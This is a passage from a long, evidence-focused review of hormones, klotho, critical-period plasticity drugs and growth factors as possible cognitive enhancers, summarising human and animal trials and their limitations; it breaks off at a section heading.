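Hormones appeal to anyone hoping for a large improvement in thinking because a single hormone can change the activity of hundreds of genes at once, whereas a drug that copied a single genetic variant would do almost nothing. The body already uses this combination of changes, so a drug developer wouldn't need to know what each gene does.

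Because hormones act on many tissues, they also cause side effects. Tesamorelin, for example, makes the body release more growth hormone. According to *Exploring FDA-Approved Frontiers*, the extra hormone acts on cells in cartilage, bone, muscle, liver and fat, and the side effects include joint pain and swelling.

### Correcting a deficiency and adding more

An adult whose thyroid gland fails often thinks slowly and forgets things, and thyroid tablets usually help. A healthy person who took the same tablets would risk insomnia, tremor and an irregular heartbeat. The body keeps most hormones near a set level, and glands make less of a hormone when a person takes it as a drug. A man who injects testosterone suppresses much of his own production, so a small dose may barely change his total level, while a large dose raises it above the normal range.

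Algernon's law applies strongly to hormones in young adults, because a simple mutation could make a gland release more. It applies less to older people, because natural selection acts weakly on what happens after people have had their children. A fall in a hormone by the age of 65 therefore isn't necessarily good for the brain, and restoring a youthful level looks more promising than pushing a 25-year-old above normal. Most of the large trials have tried to restore youthful levels in older people.

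### Oestrogen after the menopause

The ovaries make much less oestrogen after the menopause, and some observational studies suggested that women who took hormones were less likely to develop dementia. The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study (WHIMS) tested this in two placebo-controlled trials. *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 and Incident Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* reports that the investigators recruited 7,479 American women aged 65 to 79 with no cognitive impairment. In one trial, the 2,947 women who had had a hysterectomy took either 0.625 mg a day of conjugated equine oestrogens or a placebo. In the other, 4,532 women took either a placebo or the same oestrogens with a synthetic progestin, which protects the lining of the womb. Follow-up averaged about five years for oestrogen alone and four for the combination, according to NEJM Clinician.

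Combined hormone therapy roughly doubled the risk of dementia. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of menopause hormone therapy* gives a hazard ratio of 2.05 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.48), or about 12 extra cases for every 1,000 women treated for five years. For oestrogen alone the ratio was 1.49 (0.83 to 2.66), so chance could explain the increase. Average scores on a test of general cognition were also slightly lower with either treatment. HealthDay's *HRT Won't Halt Dementia in Older Women* reports that the investigators stopped both trials early, the combination in 2002 because of serious side effects and oestrogen alone in 2004 because of strokes.

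These women were healthy but old, and most were many years past the menopause. Some researchers therefore proposed that oestrogen might help the brain only if treatment starts early, within a "critical window". *Estrogen, menopause, and Alzheimer's disease* summarises the relevant trials. In KEEPS-Cog, women aged 42 to 58 gained nothing from oestrogen. ELITE compared women less than six years past the menopause with women more than ten years past it and found neither benefit nor harm. Women who had taken hormones at 50 to 55 showed no harm years later.

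Age at treatment may therefore explain the damage in WHIMS, but starting early did not improve thinking. *Perspective: Estrogen and the Risk of Cognitive Decline* cites an 18-year follow-up that conflicts with the age explanation. Women who had taken oestrogen alone were 26% less likely to die of dementia, mainly because of a lower risk among those who had started in their seventies. None of these trials enrolled women in their twenties or thirties.

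### Testosterone in older men

Older men with low testosterone tend to think more slowly and have a higher risk of dementia, as *Testosterone modulation of default mode network and its effects on cognitive function* notes. This association is weak evidence that treatment would help, because poor health can both lower testosterone and impair thinking.

The Testosterone Trials, a coordinated set of placebo-controlled studies in the United States, tested testosterone treatment in men aged 65 or older with low testosterone. In 2017 Resnick and colleagues reported the results for the 493 men who also had age-associated memory impairment. After a year of testosterone gel or placebo, the two groups recalled a short story about equally well. The difference was −0.07 on a 50-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.92 to 0.79. Testosterone did not improve visual memory, spatial ability or executive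 function (planning, self-control and switching between tasks) either. Since these men had low testosterone and poor memory, they should have been among the most likely to benefit.

Trials in men with dementia or mild cognitive impairment have been tiny. Among those listed in *Testosterone, cognitive decline and dementia in ageing men*, one with 10 men found an improvement and another with 11 found none. *Psychiatric and Cognitive Effects of Testosterone Therapy in Adult Men* reports that the gains in the trial of 10 faded after six to nine months.

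Few researchers have given extra testosterone to men who already had enough. *The aporetic dialogs of Modena on gender differences* describes a trial by Cherrier and colleagues in 25 men over 50 with normal levels. After six weekly injections of 100 mg, the treated men were faster at copying patterns with coloured blocks and better at remembering a route through a room. But in 2001 O'Connor and colleagues gave younger men with normal levels twice that dose for eight weeks, and the men got worse at the block test while their verbal fluency improved. Age, dose or chance might explain why the block test results differed, since each trial had about 30 men or fewer.

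### Growth-hormone-releasing hormone, DHEA and insulin

The brain produces growth-hormone-releasing hormone (GHRH), which makes the pituitary gland release growth hormone. In response, the liver makes insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1), which carries out many of growth hormone's effects. *The GH/IGF-I Axis and Cognitive Changes across a 4-Year Period* explains that this system attracted interest because growth hormone declines after age 40 and healthy older men with more IGF-1 score higher on some cognitive tests, including those of fluid intelligence.

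Two trials of growth hormone-releasing hormone (GHRH) gave the most encouraging results for any hormone in healthy people. Vitiello and colleagues (2006) gave 89 healthy adults (average age 68) daily injections of GHRH or placebo for six months. Those on GHRH did better on the non-verbal half of a standard intelligence test and on several other tasks. In 2012 Baker and colleagues tested tesamorelin, a longer-lasting version of GHRH, in 152 people aged 55 to 87, 66 of whom had mild cognitive impairment. After 20 weeks, overall cognition had improved slightly compared with placebo (p = 0.03), and the healthy participants gained about as much as the impaired ones. Most of the gain was in executive function, and the improvement in verbal memory was not significant.

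Overlapping teams in Seattle ran both trials, so an independent replication would be valuable. Blinding may also have failed for some people, since 68% of those on tesamorelin reported side effects, compared with 36% on placebo. Research on growth hormone itself is less encouraging for healthy people. In one trial described in *GH Replacement in the Elderly*, older adults deficient in the hormone improved on some tests, but only if they had been cognitively impaired at the start.

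DHEA is a steroid from the adrenal glands that the body converts into sex hormones. Levels peak in early adulthood and then fall steeply, and American shops sell it as a supplement. Kritz-Silverstein and colleagues (2008) gave 225 healthy adults aged 55 to 85 either 50 mg a day or a placebo for a year and found no cognitive benefit. DHEA is one of the few hormones that researchers have also tested in young people. In a 2006 crossover trial by Alhaj and colleagues, 24 healthy young men took 300 mg a day for a week and did better on one measure of memory, but the trial was so small and short that the result is weak evidence until it is repeated.

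Insulin controls blood sugar, but nerve cells respond to it too. A nasal spray delivers some insulin to the brain with little effect on blood sugar. Benedict and colleagues (2004) gave 38 healthy people insulin or placebo sprays four times a day for eight weeks. At the end, those on insulin remembered about six words from a list they had learned earlier, and those on placebo about three. Immediate recall did not change. Craft and colleagues (2020) tested an insulin spray for a year in 240 people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease and found no benefit. That result does not rule out a benefit in healthy people, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2004 experiment on a large scale.

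### Klotho: the 2014 finding

The kidneys and brain make a protein called klotho. Part of it circulates in the blood as a hormone, and levels fall with age. Mice without klotho age rapidly and die young, while mice with extra klotho live longer than normal.

About a quarter of people of European descent carry one copy of KL-VS, a variant of the klotho gene. The variant consists of six DNA changes that are inherited together, two of which alter the klotho protein. *Exploiting the neuroprotective effects of α-klotho* reports that cultured cells released 1.6 times as much of the altered protein as of the usual one.

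In *Life extension factor klotho enhances cognition*, Dubal and colleagues (2014) reported that people with one copy scored higher on cognitive tests than people with none. Mice that the team engineered to make extra klotho also did better on several tests of learning and memory. Their brains had more long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between nerve cells after heavy use. They also had more GluN2B (another name for NR2B, the receptor component in Dw629's example), and a drug that blocked GluN2B eliminated the benefit.

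Klotho was interesting for enhancement as well as for ageing because young mice benefited too, and the advantage in people did not depend on their age. But the engineered mice had extra klotho throughout their lives, so the experiment did not show that a dose in adulthood would work. Later studies addressed this. *The Importance of α-Klotho in Depression and Cognitive Impairment* describes a 2017 experiment in which five days of injections with a fragment of klotho improved spatial learning and working memory in young mice.

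### The monkey experiment

Castner, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Longevity factor klotho enhances cognition in aged nonhuman primates*, tested 18 rhesus macaques aged 15 to 28, whose average age was equivalent to about 65 in a person. Each monkey watched an experimenter hide a treat in one of several wells. A screen then came down for some seconds, and the monkey had to choose the right well. The harder version of the task had more wells.

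The team chose the main dose by measuring klotho in the blood. In mice, the doses and genetic changes that improved cognition had raised klotho by 3.5 to 6 times. In monkeys, 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight raised it about fivefold. Human newborns have a similar multiple of the adult level in their blood, so the dose kept klotho within a range that people experience naturally.

Nine monkeys received one injection of that dose. Four hours later, they chose correctly more often on the hard task than monkeys did after a dummy injection. They still did better two weeks later, although Castner and colleagues estimate that half the injected klotho disappears in about 30 hours. A short exposure may therefore have caused a longer-lasting change in the brain.

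Higher doses did not significantly help. Seven monkeys received 20 micrograms per kilogram and 13 received 30, and their scores changed by only 2–5%. Castner and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of klotho keeps several signalling systems in balance, while a larger amount upsets that balance. This would fit the inverted U seen with dopamine, but mice kept improving at much higher doses of klotho. The difference between doses could also be due to chance, because with so few animals, one dose can reach statistical significance and another miss it even if their true effects are the same.

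The experiment has other limits. The monkeys took only one kind of test, had already received other drugs, and were all middle-aged or old. In most of the tests, but not all, the experimenters did not know which injection a monkey had received. Some of the researchers worked for Unity Biotechnology, which then held a licence to develop klotho. The result is a good reason to test klotho in people, but it doesn't show that a healthy 30-year-old would benefit.

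### How klotho could affect a brain it barely enters

The blood–brain barrier, a layer of tightly joined cells, keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain. Full-length klotho is about 130 kilodaltons, roughly 700 times the mass of a caffeine molecule, and *Platelet factor 4 in cognitive, immune and hematopoietic aging* explains that it cannot cross efficiently. Researchers who tracked injected klotho in mice did not find it in the brain. The smaller fragment also seems to stay out. The neuroscientist David Holtzman told Scientific American that the fragment must therefore interact with some other factor that can get in.

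Platelets, the blood cells that form clots, may supply that factor. Park, Hahn and colleagues (2023) found in *Platelet factors are induced by longevity factor klotho and enhance cognition* that klotho mildly activates platelets, which then release a protein called platelet factor 4 (PF4). Injections of PF4 alone improved cognition in young and old mice. But klotho still improved cognition in mice that could not make PF4, so PF4 cannot be the only factor involved.

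If researchers knew what the messenger was, they could measure it in volunteers and find a dose that raised it, or give the messenger itself. Because they don't, they have to judge the dose by the level of klotho in the blood, and the monkey results suggest that more klotho is not always better.

### Attempts to replicate the human finding

The 2014 result in people came from 718 older adults in three samples. *Klotho KL-VS haplotype does not improve cognition in a population-based sample* (Müller, Hinney and colleagues, 2021) reports an attempt to repeat it in Germany and reviews earlier attempts by Morar and by Mengel-From. *Klotho gene polymorphism, brain structure and cognition in early-life development* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2018) covers children and adolescents. By far the largest attempt, *Impact of APOE, Klotho, and sex on cognitive decline with aging* (Shibata, Chen and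 colleagues, 2025), used data from UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers.

| Study | Participants | People with one copy of KL-VS, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Dubal and colleagues | 718 older adults | Better overall |
| Mengel-From and colleagues | 1,480 very old Danes | No benefit |
| Morar and colleagues | 316 younger and 600 older adults | Better memory in the younger group only |
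| de Vries and colleagues, first sample | 1,387 Americans aged 3–21 | Better only under the age of 11 |
| de Vries and colleagues, second sample | About 2,300 Dutch children | No difference |
| Müller and colleagues | 1,812 Germans aged 55–87 | Slightly worse |
| Shibata and colleagues | 312,524 Britons aged 40–70 | No significant difference |

Shibata and colleagues combined nine tests, including tests of reasoning, memory and mental speed, into one score. At age 40, carriers scored 0.022 standard deviations lower than non-carriers, with a standard error of 0.014. On an IQ scale, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of 0.1. The difference did not change significantly with age or sex. UK Biobank's tests are short, and unreliable tests make a real difference look smaller, but a gain of several points would probably still have shown up.

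Such a common variant was unlikely to have a large effect. If one copy added 3 IQ points and a quarter of people carried one, KL-VS would explain 0.75% of the variance in scores (0.25 × 0.75 × 0.2²), about 26 times the average for the 148 regions that geneticists had linked to cognition by 2018. The positive result in 718 people was probably either chance or an effect limited to certain groups.

Studies of patients do not rule out a limited effect. Katonova, Andel and colleagues (2025), in *KLOTHO-VS heterozygosity, α-klotho protein levels and cognitive performance in Alzheimer's disease*, found better memory among carriers of the KL-VS variant with mild impairment due to Alzheimer's, but not among healthy volunteers. *Longevity Factor Klotho and Resistance to Cognitive Deficits* reports better executive function among carriers in two groups of patients with Parkinson's disease. *Associations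 Between Klotho Levels, KL-VS Heterozygosity and Cognition in Schizophrenia* reports the opposite in one subgroup of people with schizophrenia. Researchers who examine enough illnesses and subgroups will find some differences by chance.

The failed replications weaken the case for klotho without settling whether a drug would work. KL-VS seems to raise klotho by much less than the fivefold increase in the monkeys, and a drug can have a far larger effect than a common variant in the same gene, as statins do. But the human genetics was the main reason to expect the animal results to carry over to people, and without it, almost all the evidence comes from mice and nine monkeys.

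### Minicircle's trial

Minicircle, a company in Austin, Texas, has nevertheless begun giving people a klotho gene therapy. It plans to enrol 24 healthy volunteers aged 23 to 90 in its trial, *Safety and Efficacy of Injectable Klotho Plasmid Gene Therapy in Humans* (NCT07216781). Each is injected in the abdominal fat with a plasmid, a ring of DNA that causes cells to make klotho without altering the person's genome. Volunteers take cognitive tests and have blood tests and brain measurements before and after the injection. The testing takes place in Austin, but volunteers receive the injection at a clinic on the Honduran island of Roatán, outside the US Food and Drug Administration's jurisdiction.

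The trial began in October 2025 and is expected to finish by the end of August 2026. It is open label, so everyone knows what the participants are receiving, and it has no placebo group. It can show whether klotho rises in the blood, how long it stays high, and whether common side effects appear soon after the injection. It is too small to find rare side effects. If none of the 24 participants had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%.

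The Honduras study cannot show that klotho improves thinking, because it had no placebo group. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Hausknecht and colleagues found that people gain about 0.26 standard deviations from retaking an ability test, or about 4 points on an IQ scale. That is more than methylphenidate's average effect. Volunteers who travel to Honduras for an experimental treatment probably also expect it to work, and may try harder when they are retested. A placebo group would have had both advantages, so the researchers could have subtracted its gains from those of the treated group.

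Scores also vary by chance. If scores on two occasions have a correlation of 0.7, the average change in 24 people has a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points on an IQ scale. Only a very large gain would stand out, such as 15 or 20 points on tests with little practice effect, and attributing even that to klotho would require a placebo-controlled trial.

Progress Educational Trust's *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* (2026) reported that Minicircle had published no results but had opened a customer waiting list and planned to sell the therapy in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama that year. No results seem to have appeared since. Minicircle's founder, Mac Davis, took the therapy himself and described episodes of dizziness, an altered sense of time and fewer food sensitivities.

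The therapy may keep working for up to a year, so a person who reacted badly could not simply stop taking it. The dose is also hard to control, because it depends on how much klotho each person's cells make. Progress Educational Trust mentions a child who had weak bones and grew poorly, and whose rare disorder raised her klotho. CenterWatch's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy* describes a second trial, which gives 30 people the klotho gene together with another gene, again without a comparison group. If they improved, nobody could tell which gene was responsible.

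### Other trials of klotho in people

A better-controlled trial is under way at the same clinic, but it does not appear to measure thinking. Klothea Bio (2026) announced a double-blind study of messenger RNA that makes the body's cells temporarily produce klotho. Twenty-one healthy adults aged 25 to 75 will receive two infusions four weeks apart. Two-thirds will get the drug and the rest a placebo. The announcement lists measures of safety, blood klotho, inflammation, sleep and quality of life, but no cognitive test.

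Nobody seems to have given people the klotho protein itself in a registered trial yet. Jocasta Neuroscience, which Dubal helped found, plans to begin one in early 2027, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Jocasta expands UCSF α-klotho licence ahead of 2027 Phase I trial*. The product, JN-0413, is a synthetic form of klotho injected under the skin. BioWorld's *Series A financing at Jocasta Neuroscience to advance JN-0413* (2025) reports that the company raised $35 million to take it through Phase I.

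That one investment exceeds Altman's highest estimate, $25 million a year, for all research on enhancement by drugs and supplements. The money is for treating cognitive impairment and brain disease, although Jocasta's licence also covers enhancing cognitive function. If the company first tests safety in healthy volunteers, as is usual, it could add a full battery of mental tests and a placebo group at little extra cost. An injection of the protein would also wear off within days or weeks, so researchers could adjust the dose in a way they could not with a plasmid.

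## Whether signals from brain development can be used in adults

Klotho seems to affect the brain only indirectly, but many other molecules act directly on nerve cells as the brain grows. Two writers on LessWrong have suggested using such signals to make adults much more intelligent. One of them, Benson-Tilsen, includes "signaling molecules for creative brains" in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He hopes to find "a very small set of master regulators that can turn on larger circuits", much as hormones do. One regulator might restore a child's ability to learn. Another might make more of the brain work like the parietal regions, towards the back of the head, which he associates with problem-solving.

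Ihor Kendiukhov, who studies AI models trained on biological data, argues for targeting regulatory hubs, molecules that control many others, instead of single genes. The protein CREB1, for example, switches on a set of genes involved in memory. A drug that acted on a hub might lead nerve cells to grow more branches or adjust their connections more readily. Kendiukhov cites research in which differences in the branches of nerve cells accounted for about 25% of the differences in people's IQs. People with more branches may have grown them as children, so the finding doesn't show that an adult would benefit from growing more.

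Benson-Tilsen says he hasn't looked into the idea enough to tell whether it makes sense. Kendiukhov warns that nobody has robust estimates of how large the gain would be from any of these methods except gene editing.

### How a critical period closes

Scientists understand critical periods best in vision. If researchers close one eye of a young mouse for a few days, cells in its visual cortex start to respond mainly to the other eye, and sight through the closed eye can stay poor for life. The same treatment has little effect on an adult mouse. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* (Nabel and Morishita, 2013) reports that the mouse's critical period lasts about two weeks and peaks a month after birth. The human counterpart is amblyopia, or lazy eye, in which a child's brain receives a poor image from one eye and never learns to use that eye properly.

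The period opens when certain inhibitory cells mature. These cells release GABA, which quietens their neighbours. *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* reports that the period began early in mice with extra brain-derived neurotrophic factor (BDNF), a growth factor, probably because BDNF made the inhibitory cells mature faster. According to *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity*, it is less clear whether further maturation of the same cells also closes the period.

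The evidence is better for several molecular brakes. Nets of protein and sugar form around some nerve cells and enclose their connections. *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* (Carulli and Verhaagen, 2021) links these nets to the end of critical periods in several parts of the brain, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, carries proteins that limit new growth by acting on the Nogo receptor. Another protein, Lynx1, makes nerve cells less responsive to acetylcholine. Enzymes called histone deacetylases (HDACs) pack DNA more tightly, which keeps some genes for plasticity switched off.

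These brakes let an adult keep a skill without constantly relearning it, so anyone who wants to release them has to consider what else might change.

### Reopening critical periods in animals

Researchers have released each of these brakes in adult rodents. Most of the results below come from Nabel and Morishita's review.

| Treatment | What it acts on | Result in adult rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Chondroitinase, an enzyme | Nets around nerve cells | The visual cortex responded to a deprived eye again, and sight improved |
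| Deletion of the Nogo receptor gene | Growth-limiting signals from myelin | Juvenile plasticity continued into adulthood |
| Deletion of the Lynx1 gene | Response to acetylcholine | Normal sight returned after researchers reopened a long-closed eye |
| HDAC inhibitors | Tightly packed DNA | Animals recovered from amblyopia |
| Fluoxetine (Prozac) for several weeks | GABA and BDNF levels | Animals with amblyopia saw better |

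Only the last two could easily become pills. Chondroitinase has to go directly into the brain, and an adult can't have a gene deleted from birth.

Psychedelics may be another way to reopen a critical period. In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) studied how readily mice learn to prefer bedding they associate with the company of other mice. Young mice learn this easily. Adults normally don't, but they did two days after a single dose of psilocybin, LSD, ketamine or ibogaine. Ketamine's effect was gone within a week, while psilocybin's lasted two weeks, LSD's three and ibogaine's at least four. A higher dose of LSD did not make its effect last longer.

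The drugs restored a juvenile response to the hormone oxytocin, in which certain connections in part of the brain's reward system weaken. The activity of genes that affect the material around nerve cells also changed, which suggests a link with the nets. But learning to like a type of bedding is a narrow ability. Millions of people have taken LSD or psilocybin without any obvious large gain in intelligence, although few of them probably spent the following weeks in deliberate training.

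In *Lynx1 suppression reopens the window for effective rehabilitation after stroke in mice*, Nakanishi, Itokazu and colleagues (2026) suppressed the brake Lynx1 in adult mice instead of deleting it from birth. They trained the mice to reach for food after a stroke. Training helped if it began one week after the stroke, but not if it began after four weeks. When the team suppressed Lynx1 near the injury, late training worked too. An antisense drug, a short strand of genetic material that reduces production of a chosen protein, also made late training more effective. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a usable treatment, but the mice were recovering a lost ability rather than exceeding their normal one.

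### Valproate and absolute pitch

The best-known human experiment used valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder that also inhibits HDACs. *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch* (Gervain, Vines and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the drug could help adults learn absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. People with this ability usually began musical training before age six.

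Twenty-four healthy young men with little or no musical training took valproate or a placebo for two weeks. In the second week they watched a ten-minute video each day that paired each of six notes with a first name, such as Sarah or David. They then heard 18 piano tones and chose a name for each. Guessing would give three correct answers on average.

The 11 men on valproate averaged 5.09 correct answers, compared with 3.50 for the 12 on placebo (p = 0.02). The standardized mean difference is about 1, which is large, but with so few men the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.9. The men on valproate got only 28% of the answers right, whereas people with absolute pitch typically get 70–99% on comparable tests.

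Eighteen of the men switched treatments after a break and learned six new notes. The valproate group averaged 2.75 correct answers out of 18 and the placebo group 3.33, and neither did significantly better than chance. Gervain and colleagues suggest that the names from the first round interfered with the new ones. This is plausible, but if both rounds count equally, the drug's average advantage is only half a correct answer.

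Blinding also failed. Seventeen of the 18 men guessed correctly when they had taken valproate, mostly because of mild drowsiness or nausea. They didn't know what result the researchers expected, so their guesses were less likely to bias the results. Valproate had no clear effect on the trial's tests of memory and attention, which is disappointing for anyone hoping to raise intelligence. Gervain and colleagues say the lack of a clear effect supports their explanation, because it suggests that the drug affected learning with a critical period and not thinking in general.

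Gervain and colleagues called for a replication, but nobody seems to have published one in the 13 years since. Other researchers have cast doubt on the premise that adults can't learn absolute pitch. In *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults*, Van Hedger, Heald and Nusbaum (2019) found that some people reached the level of those with genuine absolute pitch within eight weeks, without a drug. In *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025) trained 12 musicians for an average of 21 hours. The musicians learned to name seven of the 12 notes on average, and two could name all 12 quickly and accurately in the final test. These musicians were unusually persistent, since another 36 people started the course but dropped out, trained too little or broke the rules. Still, if practice alone can produce absolute pitch in an adult, a drug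 that helps people learn it may only be speeding up ordinary learning.

The *Psilocybin research (Pitch) study*, a trial now under way at King's College London, uses the same skill to test a psychedelic. Healthy adults take either a standard dose of psilocybin or a microdose, then practise naming notes daily for the following week. The Wellcome Trust is funding the trial with £50,000 until September 2027. Participants will probably be able to tell which dose they took, so the trial will have the same difficulty with blinding.

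### Drugs for amblyopia in adults

Amblyopia is a better test because eye charts measure sight precisely and the animal results were strong. The usual treatment, a patch over the stronger eye, works best in young children. Researchers measure sight on the logMAR scale, where 0.1 equals one line of the chart.

*Fluoxetine does not enhance the effect of perceptual learning on visual function* (Huttunen, Palva and colleagues, 2018) reports a placebo-controlled trial of fluoxetine combined with patching and computer games that trained the weak eye. *Treatment strategies for amblyopia in adults* describes two other trials that combined fluoxetine with patching. *The Effect of Combined Patching and Citalopram on Visual Acuity in Adults* reports a trial of citalopram, a similar antidepressant. *Durable recovery from amblyopia with donepezil* and *Donepezil Does Not Enhance Perceptual Learning in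 Adults with Amblyopia* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2017) each report a small study of donepezil.

| Drug | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine, 3 months | Adults | Gained 2 lines, against 0.8 on placebo |
| Fluoxetine, 3 months | People aged 10–40 | Gained significantly more than on placebo |
| Fluoxetine, 10 weeks, with training | 42 adults | Gained 1.7 lines, against 1.9 on placebo |
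| Citalopram, 2 weeks | Fewer than 20 adults | No effect |
| Donepezil, 12 weeks | 16 people aged 9–37, no placebo | Gained 1.2 lines |
| Donepezil, with training | 9 adults, compared with 6 from an earlier study | Gained no more, and more slowly |

The fluoxetine results conflict. In the first trial the drug's advantage was 1.2 lines, but the 95% interval in Huttunen's trial rules out an advantage of more than about 0.6 lines. The training may explain the difference. Huttunen's participants were meant to play games for about three and a half hours a week, and that practice alone may have produced most of the improvement they were capable of. If so, fluoxetine might help people who only wear a patch but add nothing to intensive practice.

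The gain with donepezil lasted at least ten weeks after people stopped taking it, as one would expect if the drug had let the brain rewire. But the study had no placebo group, and participants under 18 also wore a patch. A randomised trial of levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, found no benefit.

Lagas, Black and colleagues (*Fluoxetine Does Not Enhance Visual Perceptual Learning*, 2016) tested fluoxetine in 20 healthy men with normal sight. Half took the drug for 19 days and half took a placebo, and for the last five days they all practised judging whether two sets of dots were moving in the same direction. Accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points a day on fluoxetine and 1.8 on placebo. With ten men in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it found no sign of the large change seen in rats.

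### Growth factors

Fluoxetine and valproate affect development indirectly. Growth factors are closer to what Benson-Tilsen has in mind because they are themselves developmental signals. But they are hard to use as drugs. The gut digests these proteins, and the blood–brain barrier keeps most of an injected dose out of the brain, so developers have tried surgery, gene therapy and small molecules that act on the same receptors.

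Nerve growth factor (NGF) supports the cells that supply much of the brain's acetylcholine, many of which die in Alzheimer's disease. In 1998 Eriksdotter Jönhagen and colleagues reported on three patients who had received NGF through a tube into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain. All three developed constant back pain, two lost a lot of weight, and any mental benefit was too small to justify continuing. NGF makes pain-sensing nerves more sensitive, and drug companies have since developed antibodies that block NGF to treat pain.

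Gene therapy was meant to avoid this by making NGF only where the brain needed it. Rafii and colleagues (2018) compared it with sham surgery in 49 people with Alzheimer's and found no benefit. Later examination of the brains of participants who had died showed that the NGF had not spread far enough to reach the target cells, so the trial was a poor test of NGF itself. An operation that missed its target is hard to justify in healthy people, who have much less to gain from it than people with Alzheimer's.

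BDNF is more relevant to learning because it helps strengthen connections between nerve cells. In 1999 researchers reported a trial of BDNF injections under the skin in 1,135 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The injections did not improve survival overall, perhaps because too little BDNF reached the nervous system. In 2021 the University of California San Diego announced the first trial of BDNF gene therapy for Alzheimer's and milder memory impairment, in which surgeons would treat 12 people.

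A pill that activated TrkB, BDNF's receptor, would be much easier to take. A plant compound called 7,8-dihydroxyflavone seemed to do this in a 2010 study, and shops now sell it as a nootropic. But Boltaev and colleagues (2017) tested it and other supposed TrkB activators in cultured nerve cells, and none activated the receptor. The compound may still affect animals in some other way. AlzeCure, a Swedish company, has a drug called ACD856 that instead strengthens the response of TrkB and related receptors to the growth factors already present. This could be safer than switching the receptor on everywhere, because the drug would have most effect where the brain was already releasing BDNF.

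Hepatocyte growth factor (HGF) also encourages nerve cells to form connections, through a receptor called MET. Researchers at Washington State University developed dihexa, a small molecule intended to strengthen this signal, and reported that it improved memory in impaired rats. Online sellers often repeat that dihexa is ten million times as powerful as BDNF. That figure refers to the concentration needed to produce new connections in a dish and does not measure how much a person's thinking would improve. No trial of dihexa in people seems to have been published.

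Athira Pharma tested a related drug, fosgonimeton, in about 300 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's. In 2024 it announced that daily injections for six months had produced no significant benefit on the main measure of thinking and daily function. The early science was also in doubt because a company investigation concluded in 2021 that the chief executive had altered images in papers from her doctoral research.

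All these failures were in people with disease, so they are weaker evidence about healthy brains.

### The "Doogie" mice

Dw629's favourite example, the mice with extra GluN2B (NR2B), also depends on a developmental signal. The NMDA receptor helps the brain link events that happen close together in time, because it opens only when a signal arrives at a cell that is already active. Receptors containing GluN2B stay open longer, so they can link events that are further apart. Young animals have a lot of GluN2B, but another component, GluN2A, replaces much of it as they mature.

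In 1999 Joe Tsien's team at Princeton gave mice extra copies of the GluN2B gene that were active mainly in the front part of the brain. As adults, these "Doogie" mice remembered a familiar object better than ordinary mice did after one and three days, but not after a week. They also learned the position of a hidden platform in a pool faster and had stronger memories of a place where they had received a shock. When the shocks stopped, they lost their fear sooner, which suggests more flexible learning and not just stronger memories.

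Two years later, another team found that these mice reacted more strongly to lasting pain, which is the kind of hidden drawback that Algernon's law predicts.

No safe, selective drug has followed, partly because a drug cannot easily copy the effect of the extra gene, which made the mice produce more of the GluN2B component. Most drugs act on receptors that are already there. A receptor that stays open longer also lets more calcium into the cell, and too much calcium can cause seizures or kill the cell. Drug companies have developed selective drugs for GluN2B, but mainly to block it, as treatments for stroke, pain and depression. Spermine, which the body makes, can strengthen GluN2B receptors, but it also acts on many other targets.

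Some sellers of the supplement magnesium L-threonate market it as an indirect way to raise GluN2B. In 2010 Slutsky and colleagues reported that it raised GluN2B in rats and improved their learning. In a 2022 trial, 109 healthy Chinese adults took either a placebo or a formula containing the supplement for 30 days, and those on the formula improved more on a memory test. The formula also contained other nutrients and the researchers did not measure GluN2B, so the result is weak evidence that the supplement improves memory by raising GluN2B.

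### Lost connections and forced growth

Benson-Tilsen raises the possibility that some learning windows close permanently because the brain has pruned long-range connections that it can't regrow. The animal experiments only partly address this possibility. Rodents recovered sight because enough of the pathway from the weak eye had survived, and Nakanishi's team saw changes in dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths where cells receive signals. Neither result shows that an adult brain can rebuild a long-range connection it lost in childhood. If high intelligence depends on such connections, releasing the brakes on plasticity in adulthood would be too late to restore them.

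Pruning may also contribute to intelligence. Kendiukhov notes that in more intelligent children the brain's outer layer thickens for longer and then thins more vigorously in adolescence. A drug that returned an adult's brain to an earlier stage might undo some of that refinement. Children pick up accents more easily than adults but are much worse at reasoning, so greater plasticity is not the same as greater intelligence. An adult with a reopened critical period would still need something to practise, and nobody has shown what kind of practice would raise general intelligence.

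Growth that spreads too widely could do serious harm. In 1999 Croll and colleagues found that mice with extra BDNF had more severe seizures and did worse on one test of learning. TrkB and MET also drive the growth of some cancers, and oncologists use drugs that block them. Kendiukhov acknowledges these dangers and proposes making connections more responsive to learning instead of forcing them to grow, so that only circuits in use would change. ACD856 might work somewhat like this, but nobody has shown that it improves learning in people.

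Dissolving the nets may threaten memories formed during treatment more than older ones, which would be a serious drawback for someone who took the drug to learn. Nabel and Morishita describe an experiment that used chondroitinase to dissolve the nets in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, in adult mice. If the mice received it before they learned to fear a sound, later training could erase the fear permanently. Receiving it after they had learned the fear made no difference. Suppressing Lynx1 may have drawbacks too. In mice, it increased the loss of spines as well as the growth of new ones, and mice without Lynx1 from birth have poor attention.

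### What researchers have tested in healthy people

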